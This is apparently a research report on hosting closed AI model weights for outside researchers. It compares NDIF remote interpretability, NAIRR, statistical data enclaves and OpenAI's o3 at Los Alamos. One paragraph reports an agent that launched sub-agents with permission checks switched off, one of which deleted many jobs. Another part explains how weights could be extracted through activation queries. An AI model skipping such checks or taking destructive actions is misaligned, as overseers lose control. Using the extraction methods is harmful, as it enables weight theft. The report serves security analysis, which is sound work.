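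The online post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues from the company's ASL-3 standard, under which Anthropic commits to strong protection against corporate espionage teams. The post counts teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon among them. All three companies offer Anthropic's models through their clouds, so some of their employees may have physical access to machines that hold the weights. Anthropic requires these partners to maintain equivalent controls, including protection against insiders. These controls should help against a rogue employee, but they offer weaker protection if the partner itself steals the weights. The post makes a reasonable case about the wording of the commitment, but it is an outsider's inference, made without an inspection.

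The blog post on the security aspects of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report notes that the company redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. Anthropic also says that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop sophisticated insiders or states with novel attacks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* and thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* both note that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can request an outside review of the report but had not done so.

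A staff member of METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking the monitoring of Anthropic's internal AI use. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has fixed some of them.

Two incidents in the August report show how such a platform can fail without losing the weights. In one, in April 2026, contractors at data-labeling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, which gave them access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of finding out. Meta could not do this with LLaMA, but Anthropic could because the contractors never had a copy of the weights.

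In the other incident, an employee gave an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Anthropic neither logged nor automatically monitored this employee's AI use. Outdated instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic discovered the agents only because of the deletions. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no record to confirm this. New controls would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks, but automated monitoring still does not cover all employees or all work on sensitive machines.

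A host for outside performers would face the same pressure to make exceptions, since unusual experiments are a large part of why performers need the model. Anthropic currently plans to complete a strong majority of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. Its policy describes such targets as public goals and ["not hard commitments"].

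## The National Deep Inference Fabric: remote experiments on open models

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) already lets researchers outside the big companies read and change the internals of large models over the internet. It runs the models on shared machines and offers only those whose weights are public.

A university team can do little with a model's public weights if it can't run the model. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the service, examined 184 papers on the internals of open models. In 2019 and 2020, the median open model released was 2.7 times as large as the median model that researchers studied. By 2024, the ratio had grown to 10.3.

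### Who runs it and who uses it

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern University in Boston for the project. HigherGov, a website that tracks government awards, lists a four-year agreement from May 2024, with about $6.2 million committed so far. A team led by the computer scientist David Bau writes the software. The machines are at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports that NDIF also draws on NAIRR, a national program that gives researchers computing resources.

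In 2026, NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* listed the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 as "hot" models, and the 405-billion-parameter version and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 as "warm" ones. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* adds others, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and an image generator. Users can ask the service to load other open models, including checkpoints, which are snapshots from partway through training.

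"Warm" presumably means that the service loads the model only when someone requests it. NDIF has six smaller machines and one large one, whose eight H200 processors have about 1.1 terabytes of memory in total. At two bytes per parameter, the largest Llama takes up 810 gigabytes, so the large machine cannot hold both it and DeepSeek-R1 at once. The large machine could not hold Kimi K3 either, because its download alone is 1.56 terabytes. NDIF therefore serves large models, but not the strongest open models of 2026.

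Access is free, but NDIF's *The Fabric* limits the NSF-funded machines to educational and research users who have a US affiliation or collaborator. NDIF measures its reach more by institutions and papers than by users. It counts more than 100 universities and laboratories, over 1,200 online forum members and over 110 papers that used either the service or its software. The software also runs on researchers' own hardware, so many of those papers may not have used the shared machines. A separate list of research using NDIF has 32 papers.

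### From a few lines of code to a changed answer

A researcher writes the experiment with NNsight, an extension of PyTorch, which is standard software for building neural networks. NNsight first fetches a "meta" version of the model, which has the name and shape of every part but no weights. The researcher writes ordinary code, for instance to read the output of one layer or set three neurons to 10. NNsight records these steps without running them and stores them as an intervention graph, which lists the operations on the model's internals and shows which results each operation uses.

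NNsight sends the graph to NDIF as text. The server queues it, runs the model, and carries out each operation when the model reaches the relevant layer. The researcher gets back only the values they marked for saving.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues define this formally. The model is a graph C = (V, A, E), where V is the set of values, A the set of operations and E the arrows between them. The experiment adds a second graph, C′ = (V′, A′, E′), and two sets of arrows that connect it to the model:

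- **Getters**, G ⊆ V × A′, carry a value from the model into one of the researcher's operations.
- **Setters**, S ⊆ V′ × A, carry a result back into one of the model's operations.

The combined graph can't contain a loop. A researcher can't feed a value from layer 20 back into layer 5 during the same run, because layer 5 has already finished. Feeding it back takes a second run, and NNsight can bundle several runs into one request.

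One of the paper's examples uses two prompts, "The Colosseum is located in the city of" and "The Louvre is located in the city of". The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 processes both together. A getter takes the output of layer 5 at the last token of "Colosseum", a list of 4,096 numbers. A setter writes those numbers over the ones at the last token of "Louvre". The model then completes the Louvre prompt with "Rome" instead of "Paris". This technique is called activation patching, and the result suggests that the model had stored the landmark's identity at that token and layer.

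The size of the export depends on how the researcher writes the last step. The paper's code saves the model's full output, which is a score for each of about 128,000 possible next tokens at every position in both prompts. With about ten tokens per prompt and two bytes per score, the output is roughly 5 megabytes, so three such runs would nearly use up the 17-megabyte daily allowance in the earlier example. If the researcher instead picks the highest-scoring token inside the graph, the server returns a single number.

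### Speed, and many users on one model

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on a batch of 32 prompts. They ran it directly on a machine with four H100 processors, then remotely through an NDIF server on the same kind of hardware. Most of the models they tested came from OPT, an older model family from Meta.

| Model | Loading, direct | Loading, NDIF | Patching, direct | Patching, NDIF |
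|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 125 million parameters | 0.6 s | 0.1 s | 0.02 s | 0.5 s |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 3.5 s | 0.3 s | 0.3 s | 0.6 s |
| OPT, 66 billion | 23.7 s | 0.4 s | 1.9 s | 2.7 s |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 43.6 s | 0.7 s | 2.0 s | 2.4 s |

NDIF saves time because the model is already loaded, but patching is slower remotely than locally for every model in the table. A researcher who loaded the 70-billion-parameter Llama once on their own machine and kept it running would spend less total time than with NDIF after about 114 batches, or after 27 with the largest OPT model. But few academics have four H100s to themselves.

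The paper also compares NDIF with Petals, a system that spreads a model over volunteers' computers. The two were about equally fast at ordinary inference, but NDIF was much faster at patching because a Petals user has to download the activations, change them and send them back before the model can continue.

NDIF saves memory by letting users share one loaded copy of a model. Ten teams that each loaded their own copy of the largest Llama would need 8.1 terabytes. In the version the paper describes, users take turns. The server attaches one user's operations to the model, runs it, and removes them before starting the next request, so no user finds another's changes in the model. The team tested this by simulating between 1 and 100 simultaneous users, each requesting the output of a random layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama on a prompt of up to 24 tokens. The median response time rose roughly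 in line with the number of users, and waiting times became less predictable. The team planned to let several users share a single run.

Those are short requests on a small model. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence from real use, in a trial in Germany. NDIF's software ran on eight mid-range processors at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences, and 16 interpretability researchers from seven European countries had access for about six weeks. Use rose to more than 700 requests in a day. Most requests succeeded, but the models sometimes froze, and some runs crashed when a model was spread over several processors. Downloading activations took up to 30 minutes.

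About half of the researchers who gave feedback estimated that the service saved them 10–30% of their time, and a third estimated 30–50%. Few gave feedback, however, and the percentages are consistent with as few as six respondents. They also mostly used GPT-2 and an 8-billion-parameter model, which many laboratories could run themselves. The pilot provides fair evidence that researchers like working this way, but little evidence about work on the largest models.

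### Which experiments fit

NNsight supports all 217 of PyTorch's basic operations on arrays of numbers, so most interpretability methods work with it. Researchers can read and replace activations, compute gradients and train linear probes on the server. They can also train a small adapter, a set of extra weights that adjusts the model's behavior while the original weights stay fixed. The server creates the adapter beside the model and sends back only the final result.

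NDIF isn't suited to full training runs because all its users share the same weights. A user who wanted to change all the weights permanently would need a separate copy and far more memory. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, so training the 70-billion-parameter Llama would take about 1.1 terabytes, nearly all the memory on NDIF's largest machine.

An intervention graph also cannot include code that works below the level of PyTorch, such as a custom routine for the processor or a new way of dividing the model among machines. A performer studying how to run models more efficiently would need a different kind of access. Very large exports are possible in principle but quickly become impractical, as the half-hour downloads in Ansbach show, even where nobody is trying to limit them.

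*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) concludes that open weights are enough for evaluating and comparing models and for much interpretability research, but that tracing a behavior to its origin in training often also requires the training data or checkpoints. NDIF can load checkpoints that a developer has published. For a closed model, the host would have to supply the checkpoints.

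### What a host of closed weights would have to add

NDIF has little reason to guard its weights, since anyone can download them elsewhere. Its experience is good evidence that remote interpretability research is practical, but it is not evidence about the risk of theft. Some of its protections wouldn't prevent theft. For example, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues write that users work on a copy of the parameters and can't change the originals. This keeps one user from spoiling the model for the rest, but wouldn't stop someone from stealing the copy.

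The software has also become more permissive than the paper suggests. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrasted their graphs with Garçon, an internal Anthropic tool that lets researchers run arbitrary code inside a model, so they cannot safely share one. But the guide NDIF published with its server software in November 2026 describes running code that users submit. A trusted user's code runs in the same process as the model, with its weights. Operators can choose to run an untrusted user's code in a separate process, though NDIF warns that this is "not a security boundary". By default, a newly installed server requires no login and treats anyone who connects as trusted. NDIF tells operators to change this before giving other people access, and its own public service requires a key. These defaults are reasonable for someone studying an open model on their own machine, but an organization hosting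 closed weights could not use them.

Such a host would have to restrict what performers can run. It could go back to accepting only graphs, allow only operations on an approved list and refuse any request to save a parameter. Even then, a performer could work out weights without requesting them. Most of a language model's weights are in matrices, which turn an input x into an output y = Wx. A performer who can set x to zeros with a single 1 in position j gets back column j of the matrix W. Repeating this for every position reveals all of W. A performer who can only read activations could collect enough different inputs and outputs to solve for W. This is a simple case of the reconstruction that Charnock and colleagues warn about.

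The host could hide the inputs and outputs of individual matrices and show only the output of whole layers, whose computation is much harder to reverse. The Colosseum experiment would still work. Another of the paper's examples sets three neurons inside layer 16 so that the model outputs "lie" instead of "truth". Those neurons are the direct input to a matrix, so researchers could no longer run that experiment. The restriction would greatly limit research that traces a behavior to particular neurons.

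Checks on output would therefore still matter, because a stolen matrix takes up as much space in the output as it does in the file. NDIF's design makes these checks easier, since all results leave through one store of saved values, where a host could measure them. In July 2024, *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) proposed limiting outgoing data so severely that stealing a very large model would take the combined allowance of all users for many months or years. Stealing a 2-terabyte model would take a year if all users together were limited to 63 kilobytes per second, about a thousandth of what the network in the Petals comparison carried.

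Bau expected researchers to tolerate this limit on downloads because NNsight lets them do the full range of legitimate work on the server. The Ansbach pilot only partly supports this. Its users wanted to chain several steps of analysis into one request and to run dictionary learning (the method behind sparse autoencoders) remotely. Without tools for this, they downloaded activations instead. They may have downloaded more than they needed because the pilot had no limit, but a closed host would still be wise to build the tools before imposing one.

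The host would need to do much more vetting than a free account requires. It would have to know who is behind each login, record what they run and be able to cut them off. It would also have to decide how much to reveal before an experiment starts. The meta version that NNsight downloads is a fairly complete plan of the model's architecture, which an AI company may consider a trade secret. The host could replace it with a simplified map that numbers the layers and hides their structure, but performers would then find it harder to design precise experiments.

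### Proposals for closed models

Bau's memo presents NDIF, the NSF service, as a pilot for a network of hosts with the same interface. Some hosts would have safeguards for closed weights, and neutral third parties would run others, with NDIF as the first neutral host. Neutrality could matter to performers as well as developers because, as Bau notes, people who build on a model are reluctant to show their data and ideas to a company that may compete with them. The drawback is that any separate host needs a second copy of the weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues instead encourage companies to offer the interface themselves, which they say is technically feasible while keeping the parameters secret.

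More recent proposals are similar but less technically detailed. Özcan and colleagues recommend sandboxed environments for research on models too risky to release. Charnock and colleagues propose deeper access for evaluators, protected by technical, legal and physical safeguards. Other researchers have run a similar tool, vllm-lens, inside hardware enclaves.

The models NDIF lists in 2026 are all still open, but a guarded facility hosting closed models could save performers a lot of time by adopting the same interface. Performers could write and debug an experiment on an open model through NDIF, then submit nearly the same code to the guarded facility, where they would lose a place in the queue with every failed run.

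## The National AI Research Resource and statistical data enclaves

NDIF gets some of its computing power from a larger federal program, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which offers American researchers computers, data sets and AI models that few could afford alone. NAIRR does not appear to hold a closed model that many performers could share, though it seems an obvious place for one because it already serves hundreds of research teams. Its NAIRR Secure branch does let researchers compute on medical records that they may not take away, and social scientists have worked under similar rules for decades. Their experience gives some idea of the burdens of working in someone else's guarded facility.

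### From a pilot to an operations center

A task force that Congress called for in 2020 finished its plan for NAIRR in 2023. NSF launched a pilot in January 2024 with companies, nonprofits and other federal agencies. According to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*, the pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF decided to make it permanent.

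On September 1, 2026, NSF announced an operations center to run the program. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it, with help from the Texas Advanced Computing Center, and will receive $35 million over five years (Bruch 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). The operations center will run a single website, coordinate the organizations that supply resources, and train users. The award pays for coordination and support, and the computers stay with the universities, national laboratories and companies that own them. By the time of the announcement, the pilot had served about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states.

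### What researchers receive

Through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), researchers can get time on publicly funded supercomputers, credits for commercial cloud services, software and help finding data. NAIRR does not store data sets, according to Antypas and Mirel's *Building the Future*. It also does not pay for the research, so applicants need other money for salaries.

Closed models come only as a service. When the pilot began, OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and effects on society, and Anthropic offered API access to Claude for ten researchers working on climate change, according to NSF. Michael and Middelkoop (2025), in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, show what a good request for such a service looks like. A public data website expected to use 50 million input tokens and 75 million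 output tokens of OpenAI's GPT-4o each month, and asked for $16,000 for a year. (At the prices it quoted, the tokens come to $16,500.)

Credits of this kind give users black-box access. No contribution that NSF lists includes the weights of a closed frontier model, so NAIRR users who want to study a model's internals have to use an open one.

The machines have enough memory to hold a closed model. San Diego's share includes 136 H100 processors with about 10.9 terabytes of memory in total, assuming the usual 80 gigabytes each, which is about five times what a 2-terabyte model needs. Security is the bigger obstacle, because NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* leaves privacy and security to each supplier, so a developer could not approve NAIRR as a whole. The developer would have to inspect one computing center, probably demand expensive changes there, and persuade the center to accept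 them on a machine that serves many other users.

### How long a request takes

An applicant writes up to three pages on the scientific goal, the resources needed, the support required and the team. At least two reviewers judge whether the project fits the program's priorities, is feasible, and is ready to start. A committee that includes every supplier then matches the approved projects to resources. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) reports that applicants hear back within three months and start work one to three weeks later, so they may wait nearly four months in total. They must use up the resources within twelve months.

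A faster route, opened in 2025, lets researchers request a small amount of one resource for up to three months and get an answer from reviewers within two weeks. An organization hosting closed model weights could copy this, since a short trial would show whether an experiment works before researchers request longer access.

Demand has exceeded supply from the start. Reviewers approved of 50 projects in the first round, but the program had resources for only 35, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*. In *Two Years In*, OpenMined, a privacy software nonprofit and one of NAIRR's suppliers, complains of delays in the first year, rejections without clear recourse, and little chance to talk to applicants before a decision. It also says the program improved significantly in the second year.

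Applicants who want only government resources can ask NAIRR to hide their proposals from its company partners. A public host could adopt the same rule to address Bau's concern about competitors, but a developer hosting its own model would usually have to see the experiments.

NAIRR's reviewers do not assess whether an applicant might steal something. Users must work through an eligible organization in the United States, but most resources have no citizenship requirement. If closed weights were involved, a background check would add to the existing wait.

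### NAIRR Secure at Oak Ridge

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy (DOE) lead NAIRR Secure, which serves researchers whose data, mostly health records, come with legal or privacy restrictions. DOE contributed Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. DOE had planned to retire Summit at the end of 2023 but kept it running through October 2024 for the NAIRR pilot (DOE 2024).

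Researchers on Summit could use CITADEL, a security framework that Oak Ridge developed with the Department of Veterans Affairs. According to OLCF's *Citadel User Guide*, it lets them process medical records and other protected material, including data under arms-export rules. The design makes a second supercomputer unnecessary. *Disease detection at the speed of life* (Hanson, 2024) describes a secure file system and secure access to Summit's processors, which then run the job much like any other.

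An earlier project on veterans' health shows how this works. Oak Ridge keeps the health records in a computing environment cut off from its open network. According to ORNL, researchers enter it from a workroom reserved for that purpose. From there, they open a secure tunnel to Summit and run the calculation, a project leader told insideHPC in *Oak Ridge Lab and Veterans Affairs Use Summit Supercomputer Security Framework* (2022). NAIRR later took over this working system and opened it to more people.

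An organization hosting closed weights could use the same layout to rent time on a large shared machine. But it would have to trust the machine's administrators and clear every trace of the model from memory before the next user's job. RAND's highest Security Level rules out sharing a machine this way because it requires a completely isolated network.

Few published results mention NAIRR Secure. OpenMined's *One Year In* describes one, an Oak Ridge project that uses NAIRR Secure resources to generate artificial cancer reports. Hospitals cannot freely share real pathology reports, so the team is testing whether a language model can write realistic ones that others may use. Gounley, who presented the work, describes the goal as preserving privacy while keeping the reports useful. A model trained on confidential reports may have memorized some of them and could reveal them in its outputs, even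 though the original files never left. A weights host faces a similar difficulty.

### NIH's patient records and a five-month shutdown

NIH runs a much larger research enclave, the National Clinical Cohort Collaborative (N3C), which holds patient records from hospitals across the country. It first covered Covid-19 and is expanding to other diseases. Palantir, a data analysis company, contributed computing time and support to both NAIRR Secure and this expansion.

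NCATS's *N3C Community Forum* (2026), a presentation by the NIH center in charge, sets out the path that it is introducing for each project:

1. The researcher submits a request with a precise rule for selecting patients, proof of ethics approval and a list of the data needed. Other researchers offer informal comments.
2. Each hospital whose patients match the rule can withdraw its data from the project. If a hospital does not answer within a set number of days, N3C counts that as consent.
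3. An NIH committee makes the final decision, weighing privacy, policy and the chance of technical success.
4. N3C builds a workspace that contains only the approved records, and the team analyzes them there. The system logs everything the team does.
5. The researcher asks to export results. Only aggregate results may leave, and only after a privacy review.
6. Permission expires after one year. The researcher can renew it twice.

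A weights host could use most of this process unchanged. The workspace in step 4 would contain permitted operations instead of records, so a team studying one layer of a model would get tools for only that layer.

N3C also shows the risk of everyone depending on one facility. It went offline on September 27, 2025, because its parent department was negotiating prices for technology platforms across all its agencies, and N3C had to pause until the payment terms were settled. The closure was unrelated to security or N3C's performance. Researchers had access for twelve days in December to retrieve their code, but the enclave did not reopen to existing users until about the end of February 2026.

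Staff had backed up more than 100,000 pieces of code and 1,022 of 1,034 projects, but researchers had to reapply for projects that NIH had already approved, which took three or four business days. They also had to rebuild their intermediate data sets and adapt their code, because the reopened system no longer supported the tool many had used to write it. According to NCATS's *N3C Getting Restarted Guide* (2026), only two of more than 190 past data releases remained available to them, which makes it harder to repeat an old analysis exactly. The enclave was still closed to new users in April.

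No records left the enclave during the closure, so N3C met its own main standard. But its users lost access, which is a risk with any shared hub. NCATS has since split the system into separate parts that it can move to another supplier. A host of model weights could reduce the same risk by keeping an encrypted spare copy at a second guarded site, though this would give thieves a second target.

### One project through a Census data center

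Holders of confidential data do not always require an enclave. NCSES, NSF's statistical agency, lends some restricted data to licensed organizations that submit a security plan and signed confidentiality pledges. Misuse can lead to a fine or prison. NIH lets approved users download some genetic data, but since January 2025 new agreements have required them to keep it on systems that meet a federal security standard. UCSF's *Cybersecurity Update for Approved Users of NIH Controlled-Access Genomic Data* warns that this may raise a project's costs. These arrangements resemble Meta's release of LLaMA, but add inspections and criminal penalties to the license.

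American statistical agencies use the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers for their most sensitive records. These are more than 30 secure rooms, mostly at universities and Federal Reserve Banks. The Census Bureau runs the network with other agencies.

Suppose an economist wants to know whether factories that install robots lay off workers. Public statistics show totals for whole industries, but the answer requires records of individual factories, which the Census Bureau must by law keep confidential. The economist first writes a proposal that explains the question, the method, the records needed and the kind of results expected. Before giving access to its own records, the Bureau must also find that the project would benefit its statistical programs, even if the economic question is a good one.

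If the Bureau approves, the economist goes through a background check, including fingerprints, and swears a lifelong oath of confidentiality. Breaking the oath can mean five years in prison and a fine of $250,000. The proposal usually takes several months and the background check can take a few more, so half a year or longer may pass before the economist sees any data.

The economist works at a terminal in the secure room, which displays a session on the Bureau's servers. They can run any analysis on the approved records but cannot copy files out. A specialist then checks that the results don't reveal information about a particular person or company. A table with only two factories in one cell would fail, because each owner could subtract their own figure from the total and learn the other's. The review often takes days or weeks, and if a journal's referees ask for new tables, those need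 another review.

### Sending code to the records in England

OpenSAFELY, which a team at the University of Oxford built with partners in 2020, covers the records that family doctors keep on most people in England. It gives researchers no terminal, and they never see the records.

OpenSAFELY gives researchers dummy data with the same structure as the real records but invented contents, which they use to write and debug their analysis. The platform then runs the finished code on the real records where they are stored. Trained staff check the resulting tables and charts before release. The platform also publishes the code and a log of every run, so outsiders can see what each team did with the records. One of its first studies, in 2020, used the records of about 17 million adults to find out who was most likely to die of Covid-19.

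This design works better for researchers who know in advance what they want to calculate than for those who find their questions by looking through the data, because dummy records contain no real patterns. Performers who rehearse on an open model would have an advantage because they could explore its real internals and behavior, though they would not see behavior that only a stronger model shows.

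OpenSAFELY's public log would be harder to adopt for AI experiments. AI companies and university teams may not want rivals to read their experiments while they are running, and publishing an experiment that removes a model's safeguards could be dangerous. A host could delay publication or show the log only to an auditor.

### What access does to research

*How Does Data Access Shape Science?* (2023), by Abhishek Nagaraj and Matteo Tranchero, provides the best measurement of how enclaves affect research. The Census Bureau opened its data centers in one place after another over several decades, which let Nagaraj and Tranchero follow economists before and after a center opened near them and compare them with economists who did not yet have one.

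After a center opened, use of the confidential data spread among local researchers. Empirical economists published more articles in the leading journals, and other researchers cited their work more often, as did government reports and other policy documents. Some of the gain went to economists who never used the data themselves, perhaps because they learned from colleagues who did.

The result suggests that distance seriously hinders research. Economists in other cities had the same legal right to apply and could travel to an existing center, yet having a local one still made a difference. If an organization hosting closed model weights admitted outside researchers only in person, it would probably favor those who live nearby, and much of the benefit of outside research might be lost. Remote access removes the need to travel, but researchers still have to wait for approval.

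The study does not show how much the enclave itself slows research, because it compares having a data center nearby with having one far away. For a weights host, it would be more useful to compare an enclave with a copy on the researcher's own computer, but no economist had such a copy, so nobody could make that comparison. There is also some doubt about the cause, because a university that can raise the money for a data center may be hiring better economists at the same time. Comparing the same people before and after the opening deals with part of this problem, but it does not account for a department that was already improving.

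AI research also moves faster than economics. Records of factories in the 1990s stay the same while an economist waits nine months for access, but a developer may replace a frontier model in that time. A given delay therefore probably harms performers more than economists' experience suggests, unless the host keeps old models available.

Money seems to be a smaller obstacle for individual researchers. The University of California, Riverside, charges a project $135 to set up a workspace in its research enclave and $407 a year for support, plus the cost of the computing it uses, according to UCR Research Computing's *UCR Secure Research Enclave* (2026). These fees cover only part of the cost, because the university pays for the security infrastructure and the staff who maintain it. Access also takes time, since researchers have to agree on a security plan, sign a memorandum and attend a training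 session before they can log in.

### How far the comparison holds

Statistical data enclaves give facilities that host model weights a tested way to choose projects, vet people and keep logs. They are a poorer guide to checking what goes out, because model weights are large, whereas a few bytes of data from an enclave can do harm. If a table shows that a village has one patient with a rare disease, the neighbors may know who it is. A limit on how much data can leave doesn't prevent this, so a person has to read the table and consider what it reveals.

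A leak of model weights is dangerous only if it is large. A thief in a Census data center could memorize a company's sales figure or write it on a hand, but nobody can steal a model that way. If a screen showed a thousand weights at a time, copying a model with a trillion parameters would take a billion photographs, or almost 32 years at one photograph per second. Software can measure the size of an export immediately, so a host could release small results automatically and spare performers the wait that economists face.

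Human review would not work for large exports. One layer's output for the last token of each of 10,000 prompts, which takes up 246 megabytes in the earlier example, contains about 123 million numbers. No reviewer could read them all or tell whether someone had hidden a piece of the weights among them.

The two problems become more alike when a researcher takes out many small results. Suppose a record enclave releases the total sales of ten companies, $500 million, and later the total for nine of them, $430 million. Each figure looks safe, but anyone who subtracts one from the other learns that the tenth company sold $70 million. A performer who collects a model's answers for distillation likewise combines individually harmless answers into something valuable.

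Statisticians have a formal way to limit this buildup, called differential privacy. It adds random noise to results so that no one person's record has much influence on them. Let M be the method that produces the results, and let D and D′ be two data sets that differ in one person's record. The method satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S].

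With ε = 0.1, one person's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%. The values of ε add up over successive releases, so ten releases at 0.1 each weaken the guarantee to ε = 1, which allows the probability to rise by a factor of 2.7. An enclave can therefore limit a project's total ε and stop releasing results when the project reaches that limit. More noise gives more privacy but less accurate results, a tradeoff that Hanson notes in Oak Ridge's work on cancer records.

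A weights host can set a budget like the one used in differential privacy, but the budget would not carry the same guarantee. Differential privacy hides each individual while preserving the overall pattern in the data. With a model, the overall pattern is what a thief wants to copy and what the performer wants to study, so noise strong enough to hide it would ruin both uses. The host could still count everything a performer takes out over the life of a project, but it would have no theorem for setting a safe limit.

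The likely attackers also differ. Record enclaves rely heavily on oaths and the threat of prison, which work well on researchers with careers to protect but do little to deter a foreign intelligence service that has stolen a researcher's password. Medical records attract such attackers too, but a frontier model is worth far more to a state than one county's factory statistics. A good security record at a Census data center is therefore weak evidence that the same safeguards would protect a model's weights.

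## OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos and the Genesis Mission

Nuclear weapons laboratories have far more experience than universities or statistical agencies in keeping secrets from foreign intelligence services. In 2025 OpenAI placed a copy of a closed model at one of them, Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. The laboratory agreed to host the model even though it could not update the model by itself.

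### From a briefcase to a supercomputer

On January 30, 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft to install o1, or another of its reasoning models, on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Reasoning models work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. Scientists at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia would share Venado. All three laboratories belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons.

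In May an OpenAI representative arrived with armed guards and locked metal briefcases that held the weights of a newer model, o3, according to Vox's April 2026 story *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The laboratory's own announcement doesn't mention the delivery. Carrying the files by hand avoided opening a connection between OpenAI's systems and the laboratory's. The remaining danger was robbery on the way. Encryption would have made that nearly pointless, but Vox doesn't report whether OpenAI encrypted the files.

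Venado has 2,560 Nvidia chips that each combine an ordinary processor with an AI processor. If each AI processor has 96 gigabytes of memory, the system has about 246 terabytes in total, more than a hundred times what a 2-terabyte model needs. Demand still overwhelmed the system immediately, according to Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos.

Los Alamos had always planned to move Venado to a classified network. The move was under way by May 8, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025), while Vox dates it to August. On August 28, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running o3 on the classified network.

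Before the move, scientists had used Venado for work on materials, disease and the power grid. Afterwards the laboratory reserved it for national security research, such as how plutonium ages and how to guard against biological threats. Vox reports that the move cut off several ongoing projects, and that this was a big reason for planning two new supercomputers, one for weapons research and one for less classified science. A host that wants to support both kinds of research may need two machines, each with its own copy of the weights.

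### What the scientists may do

Users type questions from their desktop computers, much as the public does with ChatGPT. Livermore is in California, so the classified network presumably crosses state lines. The arrangement is therefore remote access, but over a network not connected to the internet.

OpenAI promised a "careful and selective review" of uses in nuclear security and said its researchers with security clearances would advise on safety. The acting head of NNSA said the agency was already using AI to analyze diagnostic data, plan experiments and run facilities better. Someone who can only send prompts and read answers can do much of that. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor the laboratory's mentions fine-tuning the model or looking at its internals. Vox writes that records from more than 1,000 past nuclear tests now serve as training data for AI, but doesn't say that anyone trained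 o3 on them.

A model fine-tuned on such records might memorize some of them, as a model trained on pathology reports might. The new weights would then contain the government's secrets as well as OpenAI's. The laboratory could hardly send those weights back to the company, and OpenAI would not want them circulating within the government.

Venado is good evidence that a developer will let an outside host keep its weights for scientists who use the model as a tool. It is a weak precedent for interpretability researchers because it provides little evidence about whether the developer would let them study the model's internals.

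### A second copy behind a closed network

OpenAI kept its own copy, so the installation added a place from which the weights could leak. The earlier calculation assumed that a second host was as likely to leak the weights as the developer. If the developer has a 2% chance per year of losing its copy but an isolated host has only a 0.2% chance, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.98 × 0.998, or about 2.2%. These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate why a very secure second host adds little to the risk of a leak. It doesn't reduce the existing risk, because a thief can still target the developer's copy.

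Isolation helps most against stolen logins. A spy with a Sandia physicist's password would still need a computer on the classified network, and would have only a chat window there. Getting the 2 terabytes of weights out would require a second breach of the network or a person willing to carry out a drive.

A disloyal employee is harder to stop. Background checks and the threat of prison reduce the number of such employees but don't eliminate them. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at wartime Los Alamos, passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union. Los Alamos keeps some nuclear data on magnetic tapes that a robot fetches, because the data are too sensitive for an accessible network. The lab can't protect a working model this way, because the weights have to be in the processors' memory whenever anyone uses the model.

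The laboratory was already a prime target for foreign states, so the weights probably attract few new attackers. But an intruder might steal both nuclear data and the model.

OpenAI also gave up some control over the copy at Los Alamos. When GPT-4o began to flatter users, the company restored an older version on its own machines. If o3 had a similar fault on Venado, somebody would have to bring a replacement to New Mexico, and the laboratory would have to install it. OpenAI would also depend on the laboratory to report misuse. OpenAI still lost much less control than Meta did with LLaMA, because it knows who has the copy and has an agreement with them.

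### What isolation costs

The first drawback is that the models are old. OpenAI's announcement came 210 days before the laboratory reported that o3 was running on the classified network. Some of that time must have gone into moving the machine and installing the model, which would have taken a while under any rules. But OpenAI had released GPT-5 on August 7, three weeks before the laboratory's report, so the reasoning model that Los Alamos called the latest was already out of date.

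A physicist can probably work with an older model. A performer who wants to study a dangerous behavior that first appears in the newest model needs that model, because the one in the facility may not show the behavior. Keeping the same model for months does let other teams repeat experiments on it.

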